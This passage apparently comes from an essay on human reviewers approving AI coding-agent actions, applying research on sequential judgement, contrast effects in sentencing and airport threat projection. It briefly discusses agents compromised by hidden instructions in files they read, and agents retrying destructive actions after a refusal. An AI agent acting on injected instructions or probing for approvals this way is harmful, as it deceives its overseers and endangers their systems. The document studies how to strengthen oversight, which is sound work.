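Treisman and Williams modelled each answer as shifting the criterion by an amount that shrinks by a fixed step per trial, and they estimated that the shift disappears after about three trials. For the six listeners who tended to repeat their previous answer, the averaged data imply shifts of about 0.20, 0.12 and 0.04 standard deviations from the last three answers, most recent first. Three identical answers therefore shift the criterion by about 0.36 in total, and a longer run shifts it no further. Three trials took about 12 seconds, and the experiment could not show whether the influence fades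 with the number of trials or with time. If it fades with time, a verdict would have no such effect on a prompt that arrived a minute later.

People's judgements can also shift towards what they have just seen. In *Serial dependence in the perceptual judgments of radiologists*, Manassi, Ghirardo and colleagues (2021) showed 13 radiologists a blurred grey shape on part of a breast X-ray for half a second. The radiologists then adjusted another shape to match it. On average, their answers shifted about 13% of the way towards the previous trial's shape when the two were fairly similar. The shift disappeared when the shapes were far apart on the screen, and a shape from three trials earlier had no reliable effect. Students with no medical training showed about the same shift.

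The radiologists described a shape and didn't decide whether it was dangerous, so this is stronger evidence for an effect of the previous item than for an effect of the previous verdict. Manassi and colleagues caution that they used artificial shapes and very short viewing times. They cite experiments in which longer exposure had the opposite effect. After looking at images of fatty breast tissue, people saw an intermediate image as denser.

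If something similar happens in reading, a programmer who has just approved `git push origin due-date` might mistake the next command for another upload when it begins with the same words but deletes two branches. Nobody has tested this with commands.

### A queue with 97% approvals

When nearly every verdict is "approve", the previous verdict carries little information and can explain few errors. If a reviewer refuses 30 of 1,000 prompts and the refusals are scattered at random, one refusal will directly follow another only about once. A reviewer who alternated so strongly that they never refused twice in a row would change about two verdicts. The refusal that followed another would become an approval, and an approval elsewhere would become a refusal to keep the total at 30.

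A formula from Chen and colleagues gives the same answer. Let a be the overall share of approvals. After a refusal, a reviewer with a negative β1 approves too often by −β1 × a. After an approval, they approve too rarely by −β1 × (1 − a). Weighting these by how often each situation occurs gives:

share of verdicts changed = −2β1 × a(1 − a)

With a at 0.97, β1 can't go below −0.031, because at that point the reviewer already approves every action that follows a refusal. The 3.3-point effect among asylum judges therefore could not occur in such a queue. At the −0.031 limit, the formula gives 0.18%, or about two verdicts in 1,000.

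A tendency to repeat the last verdict isn't limited in this way, but it would show up mainly after refusals. If β1 were 0.1 and the overall refusal rate stayed at 3%, the reviewer would refuse 12.7% of actions after a refusal and 2.7% after an approval.

Long runs of approvals give earlier decisions more opportunity to affect the next one. If 3% of decisions are refusals, scattered at random, a reviewer has a 22% chance of approving 50 prompts in a row. During such a run, a reviewer who expects alternation might begin to feel that a dangerous request is overdue and refuse more, while one who has become habituated to the prompt would refuse less.

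A longer run of similar cases could strengthen the expectation of alternation only if people count back that far. Chen and colleagues model the gambler's fallacy as a belief that cases are drawn from an urn without being put back. If the urn holds 100 requests and three deserve refusal, two approvals raise the expected chance of a bad request from 3% to only 3.06%. In their model the urn refills after every three draws, so a longer run has no further effect. If a reviewer imagined an urn that never refilled, the expected chance would double to 6% after 50 approvals.

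The effect of tracking would also stop growing after a few prompts. Ana, the hypothetical reviewer, stops 80% of dangerous actions and 5% of harmless ones. If agent approval worked like listening for tones, three approvals in a row would raise her criterion by 0.36, and she would then stop only 69% of dangerous actions and 2.3% of harmless ones. After 50 approvals in a row, she would be no more reluctant to refuse than after three.

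Neither process fits the fall in refusals from about 17% to about 5% in Anthropic's experiment. Expecting alternation should have raised the refusal rate. Tracking would lower it, but mostly within the first few prompts. If only the criterion changed, it rose by 0.69, nearly twice the largest shift the tone experiment would predict. Something slower probably caused most of the fall, such as habituation, fatigue or learning that danger was rare, although the late testers may also have differed from the early ones. Anthropic hasn't published the testers' earlier verdicts, so outsiders can't check how long their runs of approvals were.

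A previous decision may do the most harm just after a refusal, even though few prompts follow one. An interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests, then saw the agent try another approach and could not tell whether it was still within the limit they had tried to set. The agent's next request after a refusal like this is unusually likely to need refusing too. It also resembles the last request and comes soon after it, the conditions under which asylum judges alternated most. A reviewer who felt they had been strict enough for now would approve it.

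### Data that would decide between the explanations

The explanations make different predictions about long runs and about what follows a refusal.

| Explanation | After a long run of approvals | Just after a refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Expecting alternation | More refusals | Fewer refusals |
| Tracking | Fewer refusals, levelling off after about three approvals | More refusals |
| Stabilising | More refusals | Fewer refusals |
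| Habituation to the prompt | Fewer refusals, possibly still falling after dozens of prompts | Little change |

Companies that make coding agents already have records that could help distinguish an expectation of alternation from habituation. An analyst could add to the regression the number of approvals since the last refusal, which resets after each refusal, and the number of prompts since the session began, which does not. Suppose two users are both at prompt 60, but one last refused at prompt 55 and the other at prompt 10. If people expect alternation, the second user should be more likely to refuse. If habituation depends only on how many prompts a user has seen, the two should be about equally likely to refuse.

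In ordinary records, however, nobody has labelled which actions were dangerous, and users refuse for reasons that may also apply to the next request. Yan's study avoids the first problem by labelling each of the assistant's 18 actions as necessary or excessive. It also used two presentation orders, so the same action followed different actions for different people. The 34 participants who judged every action approved about 73% of them, which leaves more room for verdicts to alternate than a 97% approval rate. A reanalysis could estimate β1 from 578 pairs of consecutive verdicts, but 18 actions are too few to show what happens over a long run of actions.

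An experiment could control when people refuse. In one group, every tenth prompt would contain a harmless mistake, such as a misspelt file name, that the instructions tell everyone to refuse. The other group would see the correct version and could approve without a break. Half of each group would see a dangerous command at prompt 15 and the other half at prompt 65. Both positions are five prompts after the most recent mistake, so any effect of tracking should have worn off. Because the mistakes are harmless, the experiment would separate the effect of refusing from the effect of how severe the refused action was.

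If people expect alternation, participants with an unbroken run of approvals should refuse the late command more often than participants whose run was interrupted. If people habituate to the prompt, both groups should refuse the late command less often than the early one. To show whether a change in refusals came from the criterion or from sensitivity, some participants would need to see an alarming but harmless command instead.

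Such an experiment would have to be large. Suppose an unbroken run lowered the share of people who refused the dangerous command from 15% to 11.7%. With one dangerous command per person, researchers would need about 1,700 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, and Anthropic's experiment had 1,053 people in total.

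## Does a flagrant action make the next one look harmless?

A request to delete two branches of code may look minor just after a request to wipe a customer database. The deletion would do the same damage either way, but the reviewer now has something much worse to compare it with. Psychologists have found this kind of contrast effect when people judge crimes and other wrongs, although some studies found no effect and others found the reverse. A flagrant action may also put reviewers on guard and lead them to refuse more of the later requests. Nobody has published an experiment that tests either possibility on people approving agent actions.

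### Range-frequency theory

In 1965 the psychologist Allen Parducci proposed range-frequency theory to explain why people rate the same thing differently depending on what surrounds it. As Mellers and Birnbaum (1983) describe it, people who sort things into categories compromise between two habits. One is to give each category an equal slice of the range between the mildest case and the most extreme. The other is to use each category equally often. Parducci, in *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, expresses the compromise as a weighted average, which can be written as:

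J = wR + (1 − w)F

For agent actions, J would be how severe an action seems, from 0 to 1. R is the action's position in the range, and F is its position in the ranking, counted from the mildest:

R = (severity − lowest severity) / (highest severity − lowest severity)

F = (rank − 1) / (number of actions − 1)

The weight w measures how much the range matters compared with the ranking. *Theories of Contextual Judgement* estimates it at about 0.5, based on the experimental evidence.

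Suppose deleting two branches has a severity of 40 on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 100 (wiping the customer database). The table shows how severe it would seem in two short queues.

| | Milder queue | Graver queue |
|---|---|---|
| Severities | 0, 10, 20, 40, 50 | 0, 10, 40, 90, 100 |
| R | 40/50 = 0.80 | 40/100 = 0.40 |
| F | 3/4 = 0.75 | 2/4 = 0.50 |
| J | 0.78 | 0.45 |

A reviewer who rejects any action that seems worse than 0.6 would block the deletion in the milder queue but approve it in the more serious one.

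One flagrant action produces most of this change, even in a long queue. In a queue of 100 actions where 96 are milder than the branch deletion and the worst has a severity of 50, the deletion's J is 0.88. If the agent then asks to wipe the database, the top of the range doubles and J falls to 0.68. Nearly all of this drop comes from R, because one extra action hardly affects the ranking. A second request to wipe the database would lower J by less than 0.01, since the range already extends that far.

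The formula doesn't specify how long an action stays in the set that a reviewer compares new actions with. If a reviewer remembers every flagrant action for years, their range is already wide, and another flagrant action changes it little. If they compare only with the last few requests, the effect should be strong but brief.

It is also unclear how well the frequency half of the theory fits a choice between approving and refusing. Some people seem to use two categories about equally. *Punishing on a Curve* (Leibovitch, 2017) recounts a 1934 study in which doctors examined 389 children to see who needed their tonsils out. Children whom the first doctor cleared saw a second, and those cleared again saw a third. Each doctor found that about half of the remaining children needed the operation. But Claude Code users approve more than nine prompts in ten, so they don't aim for an even split. The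 frequency half probably applies better to reviewers who grade actions as low, medium or high risk.

However, rank does seem to affect judgements of wrongdoing. According to *Sentencing, severity, and social norms*, people judged the severity of their own illegal software downloading by how they thought it compared with other people's, not by how much they downloaded. Range-frequency theory may also help explain prevalence-induced concept change, in which people widen a category as clear cases become rare. *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* reports that the theory can predict the size and timing of this shift for colours, although Treisman and Williams's theory of a moving criterion can too.

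### Crimes judged after milder or graver ones

Parducci tested the idea on moral judgements by giving two groups of students different lists of 18 acts to rate. Six acts, such as poisoning a neighbour's barking dog, were on both lists. The other 12 were fairly mild on one list (cheating at solitaire, for example) and much worse on the other (using guns on striking workers). He told the students to rate each act as if it were the only one. Leibovitch reports that the students with the nastier list still rated the six shared acts more leniently.

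A rating can change without any change in how bad the act seems. Someone who has just given a murder the top score may give an assault a low one to show that they see the difference. Critcher and Pizarro (2008), in *Paying for Someone Else's Mistake*, distinguish this use of the scale from a change in perception. They point out that a change in prison sentence is harder to explain as scale use, because years in prison have a fixed meaning. If contrast affected only how people use rating scales, it could distort the risk score a reviewer gives an agent's action but should not affect the decision to approve or refuse it.

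In *Contrast effect on the perception of the severity of a criminal offence*, Rodríguez and Blanco (2016) asked 152 students in Spain to choose prison sentences. Half first chose sentences for four relatively severe offences, including negligent homicide, and half for four milder ones, including a road safety offence. Everyone then chose a sentence for the same violent robbery, for which the law allowed 12 to 36 months. Students who had seen the severe offences chose 12 or 16 months more often, and 32 or 36 months less often, than students who had seen the milder ones.

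The design could also distinguish contrast from anchoring, the tendency to stay close to a number one has just used. The group with the severe offences had chosen from longer sentences, so anchoring would have made them harsher on the robber. Rodríguez and Blanco suggest that contrast is more likely when people judge each case separately, and anchoring when they combine several pieces of information into one judgement. If so, a reviewer who answers one prompt at a time is more prone to contrast effects than one who gives a single verdict on an agent's whole plan.

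In the best-known early experiment, Pepitone and DiNubile (1976) had people consider a homicide and an assault. Critcher and Pizarro report that people rated the homicide as more serious, brutal and cruel after they had judged an assault. The reverse effect, which could cause a reviewer to miss a danger, was less dependable. The assault seemed milder after a homicide only if people had judged the homicide, not if they had just read about it.

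If the same holds for agent actions, a flagrant request would affect the next decision more when the reviewer has to refuse it than when an automatic classifier blocks it and the reviewer only sees a notice. But Critcher and Pizarro's own experiments suggest that people don't always need to judge the first action for it to affect how they judge the second. In one, 228 students read about hackers who broke into a bank's records. Some also learned that a bank manager had put off installing a security fix because she was in a hurry to get to happy hour. Those students blamed the hackers about 0.3 standard deviations more, whether they rated the manager before or after the hackers. Her lapse apparently made the crime look worse by comparison.

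Few people seem to expect this. In a pilot study, 145 other students thought the manager's negligence would make most people blame the hackers less but would not affect their own judgement. A reviewer who says the last request made no difference to them may be equally mistaken.

Contrast can change yes-or-no decisions as well as ratings and sentences. Critcher and Pizarro describe a 1982 experiment by Kerr, Harmon and Graves in which people were more likely to convict an armed robber if the evidence in the previous case was weak than if it was strong. Records of real jury service showed a similar pattern for ambiguous cases, although a later study by another team found no effect. These results concern the strength of evidence, not the severity of the crime, but they are still relevant to agent approval because a reviewer often has to decide whether a request is suspicious enough to refuse.

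### New judges in Pennsylvania

The best field evidence for contrast comes from *Relative Judgments* (Leibovitch, 2016), a study of sentencing in Pennsylvania, where every offence has a gravity score from 1 to 14. Courts there assign cases to judges at random, so some newly elected judges happened to begin with milder cases than others. Leibovitch paired judges who had started in the same district and year, one with milder cases and one with graver ones. Their caseloads had evened out after about three months, and Leibovitch compared the sentences they gave from then on.

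The judges who had begun with milder cases gave sentences that were two months longer on average, a 25% increase on the mean of eight months. They were also 6.4 percentage points more likely to choose a sentence in or above the guidelines' aggravated range. The difference disappeared after about six months. The later cases were similar in gravity, criminal record and other respects, so differences between the defendants are unlikely to explain the longer sentences.

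This evidence is about an accumulated caseload, so it doesn't show that one grave case makes the next defendant look better. The judges were also new, and may have used their first months to learn what an ordinary case looks like, as a new reviewer of agent actions would. A reviewer who trained on flagrant attacks might find a slightly excessive file deletion unremarkable, and might keep that standard for some time.

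The reviewer's role could have a similar effect. In a study of police detectives that Leibovitch cites, a major-crimes unit saw battery cases as minor and rarely investigated them, while detectives who dealt with juveniles saw them as fairly important. The major-crimes unit may simply have had more urgent work. But a dedicated reviewer who receives only the actions that a filter flags as doubtful also sees more serious actions, on average, than a programmer who sees every request. If contrast applies, the same branch deletion would look milder to the reviewer than to the programmer.

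People who label or grade text work through a queue more like an agent reviewer's. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, Gailit, Muischnek and Sirts (2025) asked people to score texts from objective to subjective. One of them said afterwards that several subjective texts in a row might have led them to rate the following ones as more objective. This is only one person's recollection, but it describes a contrast effect in a long run of written items.

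### When a grave case makes the next one look worse

Other studies have found no contrast effect, or the opposite effect. In Johnson's (1977) master's thesis, *Effect of the Severity of Crime, Attractiveness of the Defendant*, 128 students judged two cases, each a murder or an assault. An assault did not seem milder after a murder than after another assault, and a murder did not seem worse after an assault. The study was fairly small, so it could have missed a weak effect.

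A much larger set of experiments found that people are harsher on a lesser wrong after a greater one. Geiser, Silver and Small, in *Reluctance to Downplay Harm*, asked 1,168 people how severely to punish sexual misconduct by the film producer Harvey Weinstein and, as the lesser case, the comedian Louis CK. On a scale from 0 to 10, the average punishments were:

| | Lesser case | Greater case | Difference |
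|---|---|---|---|
| Lesser case first | 4.9 | 7.8 | 2.9 |
| Greater case first | 5.5 | 7.6 | 2.1 |

The lesser case scored higher after the greater one, the opposite of a contrast effect, and the share of people who gave both men the same punishment rose from 6% to 17%. People also gave more similar prison sentences for pairs of violent crimes when they judged the worse one first.

The published version, *Reluctance to Downplay*, reports seven experiments with 6,075 US adults. It proposes that the effect arises because saying one wrong is less bad than another can sound like excusing it, which reflects badly on the speaker. The effect was larger for judgements that implicated moral character and for wrongs that seemed especially important to condemn. Most agent approvals don't raise this worry about looking bad, since nobody thinks worse of a programmer for finding a branch deletion less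 serious than a database wipe. A reviewer might feel it more strongly about a request to expose medical records, especially if colleagues can see the decision.

*Judicial Scarring* (Srinivasan, 2023) reports an effect in the same direction in real courts, based on 117,915 felony sentences by 56 judges in Cook County, Illinois, from 2011 to 2022. It compares judges who had just sentenced someone for first-degree murder with judges in the same courthouse who had not. In the ten days after the murder sentence, the judges who had handed it down gave other defendants sentences 97 days longer, an increase equal to 13% of the average sentence. Most of the increase was gone after about 40 days.

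Srinivasan left out the murderers' co-defendants and their other charges, so the longer sentences went to people with no recorded part in the murder. The increase was 186 days larger for defendants of the murderer's race than for others. It also seemed larger for serious felonies than for minor ones, but that difference was less certain. The increase was apparently largest in cases that brought the murder to mind.

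The cause could be fear or anger, anchoring on the long murder sentence, or a temporary belief that violent crime is common. Srinivasan can't separate these, and can't rule out that judges had put off some of their harder cases until the murder case was over. Serious felonies made up a slightly larger share of cases just after a murder case. The analysis adjusts for the class of felony, but cases within a class may still have differed.

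*Can Judges Make Reliable Numeric Judgments?* (Rachlinski, Wistrich and Guthrie, 2015) found that trial judges' sentences also depended on the order of hypothetical cases, and attributed the result to anchoring. So legal training doesn't seem to protect people from the influence of a previous case.

The two field studies may be less contradictory than they look. The Pennsylvania judges were new, so their first grave cases could have widened the range of severity they compared crimes against. Most of the Cook County judges had years of experience and had probably sentenced murderers before. Under range-frequency theory, another murder would barely change their range, so anchoring or fear could outweigh contrast. If this untested explanation is right, the first flagrant action a programmer ever sees should produce more contrast than the tenth one a dedicated reviewer sees in a month.

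The difference in severity between the two cases may also matter. *Assimilation and contrast effects of anchoring stimuli on judgments*, a 1958 study of lifted weights, proposed that a reference weight at or just beyond the end of a series shifts judgements towards it, while a more distant one shifts them away. A branch deletion might then seem worse after a slightly more destructive command and milder after a catastrophic one. But murder is far more serious than most felonies, and the Cook County judges became harsher after a murder case, so the difference in severity can't explain all of the results.

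Comparison can also change which feature of a case people notice. Leibovitch describes an experiment by Rachlinski and Jourden in which people sentenced offenders for an outrageous fraud and a mild armed robbery. When people saw only one case, they gave the fraudster 12.3 years on average and the robber 6.8. When they saw both, the averages were 10.4 and 7.6. The robbery probably looked worse beside the fraud because the comparison reminded people that robbery is the more serious kind of crime. A dull-looking request to read a password file could likewise seem worse beside a dramatic deletion of temporary files, if seeing both led the reviewer to think about what each action puts at risk.

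### Expecting another danger

A reviewer who has just stopped a flagrant action may start to expect more of them, which would lower their criterion for stopping the next action. Wolfe's skin-lesion study shows such a shift can carry over from one piece of work to the next. People were more willing to call a lesion cancerous after a block of 80 pictures with many cancers and feedback on every answer, and less willing after a block with few cancers and feedback.

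These shifts were 0.2 to 0.5 standard deviations, and people's ability to tell cancers from moles hardly changed. The earlier block's influence was as strong in the second half of the next block as in the first, though Wolfe had expected it to wear off. The pattern also held when more than two hours separated the blocks. Wolfe likens it to education because people seem to have learned something lasting from the feedback. Blocks without feedback had no clear effect on the next block.

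A reviewer who refuses a flagrant action can often see at once that they were right, and this feedback makes some carry-over to the next decision plausible. But Wolfe's high-prevalence block contained 40 cancers, while a reviewer of agent actions may catch one danger in a month. Wolfe also varied how common the cancers were but not how obvious they were, and he compared whole blocks without examining the answer that followed each correct detection. He has published the data, so someone could examine those answers.

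The best evidence on single decisions comes from Treisman and Williams, who found that most listeners were more likely to report a faint tone if they had just reported one. But their tones came a few seconds apart and all sounded alike. No one yet knows whether catching a rare and flagrant danger makes people look harder at the next item, or for how long.

The shift could be too large. In the experiment by Wolfe and Van Wert, people seemed to base their criterion on the last two or three dozen trials. In the earlier worked example, with one dangerous action in 1,000, the best cutoff was 1.15, which stops 1.6% of harmless actions. A reviewer who judged prevalence by the last 30 actions would estimate it at one in 30 after a single catch. The best cutoff for that estimate is −0.62, which stops 35% of harmless actions. Over the next 30 actions, this reviewer would refuse about ten harmless ones,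 compared with fewer than one at a cutoff of 1.15. Real reviewers would probably shift less, but they would still refuse too many harmless actions.

Contrast and alertness are hard to tell apart in practice because they can cancel out. If a flagrant action makes everything after it look milder by the same amount, hits and false alarms change exactly as they would if the reviewer had raised the cutoff for refusing an action. Alertness lowers that cutoff. A reviewer whose refusal rate stays the same after a flagrant action may therefore have experienced both effects or neither.

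### When more suspicion is justified

A change in judgement after a flagrant action isn't always a bias. If both actions come from the same agent, the first is evidence about the second. To illustrate with invented rates, suppose one agent in 1,000 is compromised, for example by hidden instructions in a file it has read. Suppose also that a compromised agent acts flagrantly 20% of the time, and a sound one does so by mistake 0.05% of the time.

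Before the agent does anything, the odds that it is compromised are 1 to 999. A flagrant action is 400 times as likely from a compromised agent as from a sound one (20% divided by 0.05%). By Bayes' rule, the odds become:

(1/999) × 400 = 0.40

Odds of 0.40 are a probability of 0.40/1.40, or about 29%. A second flagrant action would raise it to over 99%.

The chance that the agent's next action is flagrant also rises, from 0.07% for an agent picked at random to about 5.8% after one flagrant action (29% of 20%, plus a tiny contribution from sound agents). If less obvious dangers follow the same rates, the best cutoff for the next request falls from 1.33 to −0.90, assuming a d′ of 2 and a miss 100 times as bad as a false alarm. At the lower cutoff, the reviewer would stop 97% of dangerous actions instead of 37%, but would also stop 46% of harmless ones instead of 1%.

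Few people could work with an agent if they refused nearly half of its harmless requests. Pausing the agent to find out why it made the first request would usually take less work, since one investigation could settle whether the rest of its requests are safe.

How much a reviewer's suspicion should rise after a flagrant action depends mainly on how often uncompromised agents take such actions by mistake. If they did so 0.5% of the time, the probability of compromise after one flagrant action would be about 4%. Reviewers need a rough estimate of this error rate before deciding whether a shocking request is a sign of an attack or of an error-prone agent. An error-prone agent may also deserve closer watching, but the calculation above covers only compromise.

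Suspicion should also fade if the agent's later actions aren't flagrant. Each such action multiplies the odds of compromise by about 0.8, because a compromised agent avoids flagrant actions 80% of the time and a sound one almost always does. After ten such actions, the probability of compromise falls from 29% to about 4%, and after 27 it is back to one in 1,000. This assumes that a compromised agent chooses each action independently. If the refusal leads it to try less conspicuous actions, a run of ordinary requests is weaker evidence that the agent is sound.

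This reasoning doesn't apply to an unrelated agent, whose chance of being compromised is still one in 1,000. A reviewer who refuses more of its requests because of what another agent did makes the same kind of error as a judge who gives a burglar extra months after a murder case. But two agents are unrelated only if they don't share a likely cause of trouble. In the example from Hossain and colleagues, hidden instructions in a supplier's note corrupted an agent's report. If a second agent had read the same note, a flagrant action by the first would be a good reason to check the second.

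Contrast is most harmful when both requests come from the same agent. Suppose a programmer refuses to let an agent wipe a database, and the agent then proposes to delete two branches. The first request is a reason to examine the second more closely, but according to range-frequency theory it also makes the second seem milder. The programmer may even see deleting the branches as a sensible compromise. Being more alert would help with this agent's requests, but it would do harm if it spread to every other agent in the queue.

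### Predictions for agent approval

An experiment could separate the effects by controlling what participants know. Some would see a flagrant command and others a routine one, and then both groups would review the same borderline command. To test for contrast, the experimenter would tell them that the two commands came from unrelated agents and that one command in ten was dangerous throughout. Participants would then have no reason to expect more danger after a flagrant command, so a lower refusal rate would point to contrast. In another condition, both commands would come from the same agent, and a careful reviewer should refuse the borderline command more often after a flagrant one. To test whether contrast depends on making the first decision oneself, the experimenter could show half of the participants that software had already blocked the flagrant command.

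The table shows how each effect would change people's judgement of the next action, compared with judging that action on its own. The last column gives the nearest evidence, all of which comes from judgements of crimes rather than approvals of agent actions. The rows for a single agent have no direct evidence, because these studies didn't examine two acts by the same offender.

| Previous action | Next action | Contrast | Alertness | Justified change | Nearest evidence |
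|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagrant, same agent | Clearly dangerous | Little change | More refusals | More scrutiny | No evidence |
| Flagrant, same agent | Borderline | Fewer refusals | More refusals | More scrutiny | No evidence |
| Flagrant, different agent | Clearly dangerous | Little change | More refusals | No change | Longer sentences for serious felonies after a murder case (Srinivasan) |
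| Flagrant, different agent | Borderline | Fewer refusals | More refusals | No change | Mixed: more lenient (Rodríguez and Blanco), harsher (Geiser and colleagues), no effect (Johnson) |
| Benign, same agent | Clearly dangerous | Little change | Slightly fewer refusals | Almost none | No evidence |
| Benign, same agent | Borderline | More refusals | Slightly fewer refusals | Almost none | No evidence |
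| Benign, different agent | Clearly dangerous | Little change | Slightly fewer refusals | No change | Higher severity ratings for a homicide after a milder crime (Critcher and Pizarro) |
| Benign, different agent | Borderline | More refusals | Slightly fewer refusals | No change | Harsher sentences after milder cases (Rodríguez and Blanco; Leibovitch) |

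## What has airport security learned about long shifts and planted threats?

Most of the experiments on rare dangers described so far used students or online volunteers. Airport screeners look for rare dangers for a living, and airports mainly use two methods to keep them from missing any. They limit how long a screener may sit at the X-ray screen, and they plant images of weapons in the X-rays of passengers' bags. The evidence for the time limit is weak. The evidence for planted threats is stronger, but most of it comes from laboratory experiments that used far more of them than airports do.

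### The screener's task

Airport screeners clear or reject each tray based on its X-ray image, often after only about six seconds, according to Donnelly, Muhl-Richardson and colleagues (2019) in *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*. The machine shows metal in blue and organic material in orange, which includes most explosives but also food and clothing. Where objects overlap, it shows the average color, so a metal object lying across an organic one can look green, which normally indicates something less threatening.

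In airport screening, as in agent approval, nearly every item is harmless and the reviewer is under pressure to keep things moving. The screener also controls the pace. *Determining the Optimal Time on X-ray Analysis for Transportation Security Officers* (Speed, Silva and colleagues, 2015) points out that the image doesn't change until the screener advances the belt, so a moment's inattention need not cause a miss. A permission prompt also waits for the reviewer, whereas Mackworth's pointer skipped a step and moved on.

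Airport screeners, though, may reject a tray just because they can't make out what is in it, and a colleague then usually searches it by hand. Screeners in one field study rejected 11–12% of bags, while Claude Code users refuse about 3% of prompts. Many of the rejected bags probably held forbidden but harmless things such as bottles of water. Even so, a reviewer who can pass a doubtful item to someone else has less reason to approve it than a programmer who must investigate it alone.

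### Professionals miss rare threats too

Experience does not seem to protect people from the low-prevalence effect. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite a 2013 experiment by Wolfe and colleagues that found the effect in newly trained US airport screeners. Chen and Howe (2016) write in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* that the rarity of targets affected those screeners' sensitivity as well as their criterion.

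Weatherford, Roberson and Erickson (2021), in *When experience does not promote expertise*, tested people whose jobs include checking identity cards. Each participant compared 100 faces with the photographs on identity documents, of which 10%, 50% or 90% were fake. In the second of three experiments, the researchers analysed results from 704 people, including bar staff, border officers, police and security guards. Both professionals and members of the public accepted a larger share of the fakes when fakes were rare.

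The researchers thought bar staff might do better than guards because they probably see more fakes at work, but the bar staff did no better. In a third experiment with 1,462 people, neither reported experience nor training made a difference. The participants reported their own occupations and did the task online, so they may have taken less care than they would at work.

The phone game described earlier, from a 2014 study by Mitroff and Biggs, can't show how well professionals would find extremely rare items.

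Buser, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2020), in *Why stop after 20 minutes?*, gave professional screeners a simulated version of their own task and varied how common threats were. The screeners' criterion shifted with prevalence. The experiment also showed that d′ is a poor measure of sensitivity for this work, because the two bell curves of signal detection theory have different widths. Threats vary more than harmless bags do, so their curve is wider. The researchers recommend a measure called da, which allows for this:

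da = √[2/(1 + s²)] × [z(H) − s × z(F)]

Here s is the width of the harmless curve divided by the width of the dangerous one, about 0.6 for baggage. Suppose the peaks are two standard deviations of the harmless curve apart, and a reviewer's cutoff moves from one standard deviation above the harmless peak to two.

| | Looser cutoff | Stricter cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 73% | 50% |
| False alarm rate | 16% | 2.3% |
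| d′ | 1.60 | 2.00 |
| da | 1.46 | 1.46 |

d′ has risen by a quarter, although the reviewer is no better at recognising danger. Dangerous agent actions probably vary widely too, so researchers who relied on d′ could mistake a reviewer's growing reluctance to refuse actions for an improvement in skill.

### Twenty minutes at the screen

European Union rules normally limit screeners to 20 minutes of continuous image review, according to CASRA's *Science Security* (2018), the newsletter of a Swiss research centre. They must then stop for at least ten minutes, and usually move to another job at the checkpoint. In the United States, screeners usually reviewed images for 30 minutes at a time in 2015. Buser (2023), in *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*, traces the European limit to laboratory research on vigilance, but cites only an airport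 security expert for this.

Studies of screeners give little support for a limit that short. In the 2020 experiment, one group screened for an hour without stopping and another took a ten-minute break after every 20 minutes. Detection performance did not fall in either group, and breaks did not affect it, but screeners without breaks reported more distress.

Screeners can miss more threats as time passes if images come quickly. Meuter and Lacherez (2016) used an airport's records of planted threats to track screeners for up to 30 minutes. The hit rate was stable when images came slowly, but when screeners handled more than 5.4 images a minute, it fell from 94% at first to 92% after 20 minutes and 87% after 30.

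*Time on task and task load in visual inspection* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2023) reports a later field study, which ran for more than four months at another airport. In it, 22 screeners could work for up to an hour at a time, while 19 others kept to about 20 minutes. Both groups worked in a quiet room away from the checkpoint. The average hit rate was 85.5% in the long-session group and 85.7% in the other. Within the long sessions, the hit rate fell with time only when the pace was high, as it was for about 15% of the images.

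The screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, and their sessions lasted 35 minutes on average. The study therefore supports letting people choose when to stop, but it doesn't show that everyone could work for an hour. Most of those surveyed said about half an hour was best.

Screeners in the long sessions also worked slightly faster and rejected slightly fewer bags as time went on, at every pace. Boredom probably doesn't explain the fall in hits, because it should have done the most harm when there was little to do. Exhaustion doesn't fit well either, since we would expect tired people to slow down. Buser and colleagues favour a theory that Rubinstein proposed in 2020, in which people save effort during a long search by speeding up and reporting fewer targets. An earlier laboratory study found the same pattern in professional screeners who worked for four hours. After the first hour,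 they found fewer threats, raised fewer false alarms and answered faster.

Breast screening shows that this can happen without any loss of detection. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) examined longer sessions in the English trial described earlier, using X-rays from 1,069,566 women. Readers found cancers at the same rate through 200 consecutive cases, while the share of women they recalled for more tests fell from 4.66% to 3.24% and the average time per case fell from 74 seconds to 55.

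The researchers think a stricter threshold could explain this. If readers start out recalling women on very slight evidence, they can become stricter without missing many more cancers. A similar study in Norway found that detection did fall slightly, and readers there may have started at a threshold where becoming stricter made them miss more cancers.

Breaks partly undid the change. Readers recalled 4.7% of women just after a break of 20 minutes or more, and 5% at the start of a working day. They did not find more cancers after a break, so breaks mainly added false alarms. A reviewer of agent actions might likewise return from a break more willing to refuse requests but no better at choosing which to refuse.

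Over a session, refusals of dangerous commands fell far more steeply among Anthropic's testers than hits did among busy screeners, even though permission prompts usually arrive more slowly than bags. Long hours alone therefore seem unlikely to explain the testers' steeper decline. But the testers were trying to finish coding work, which may have given them more reason to hurry.

Differences between people may matter more than the length of a shift. In the four-month study, differences between screeners explained about five times as much of the variation in hit rate as time, pace, date and time of day combined. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that students who searched well when half the pictures had a target also tended to search well when only a tenth did (correlation 0.67). An organisation could therefore learn something about a reviewer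 from a short test in which dangers are common, though nobody has shown that this works for agent actions.

### How airports plant threats

Many airports use threat image projection, in which software adds an X-ray image of a threat, such as a bomb, gun or knife, to the image of a real passenger's bag. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data as a measure* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) describes the system at a European airport. The software picks a threat from a library of about 1,000 images and places it at random in the bag on the screen. It does this to 2.9% of bags, within the usual range of 1–4%. Screeners know about the system but not which bags it will choose.

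A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software had planted one. If it had, the planted item disappears and the screener checks the bag again, because it could also contain a real threat. Otherwise, staff search the bag. Hofer and Schwaninger write in *Using threat image projection data for assessing individual screener performance* that a screener who doesn't respond to a planted item in time sees a message that they missed it.

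The software records each hit and miss. EU rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate falls below a set level. Many airports also require these screeners to pass a test before they return to screening. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their results.

Threat image projection makes threats appear more often, gives screeners feedback that real threats almost never provide, and measures how well screeners are doing. The same planted item may not serve all three purposes equally well.

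### What the scores measure

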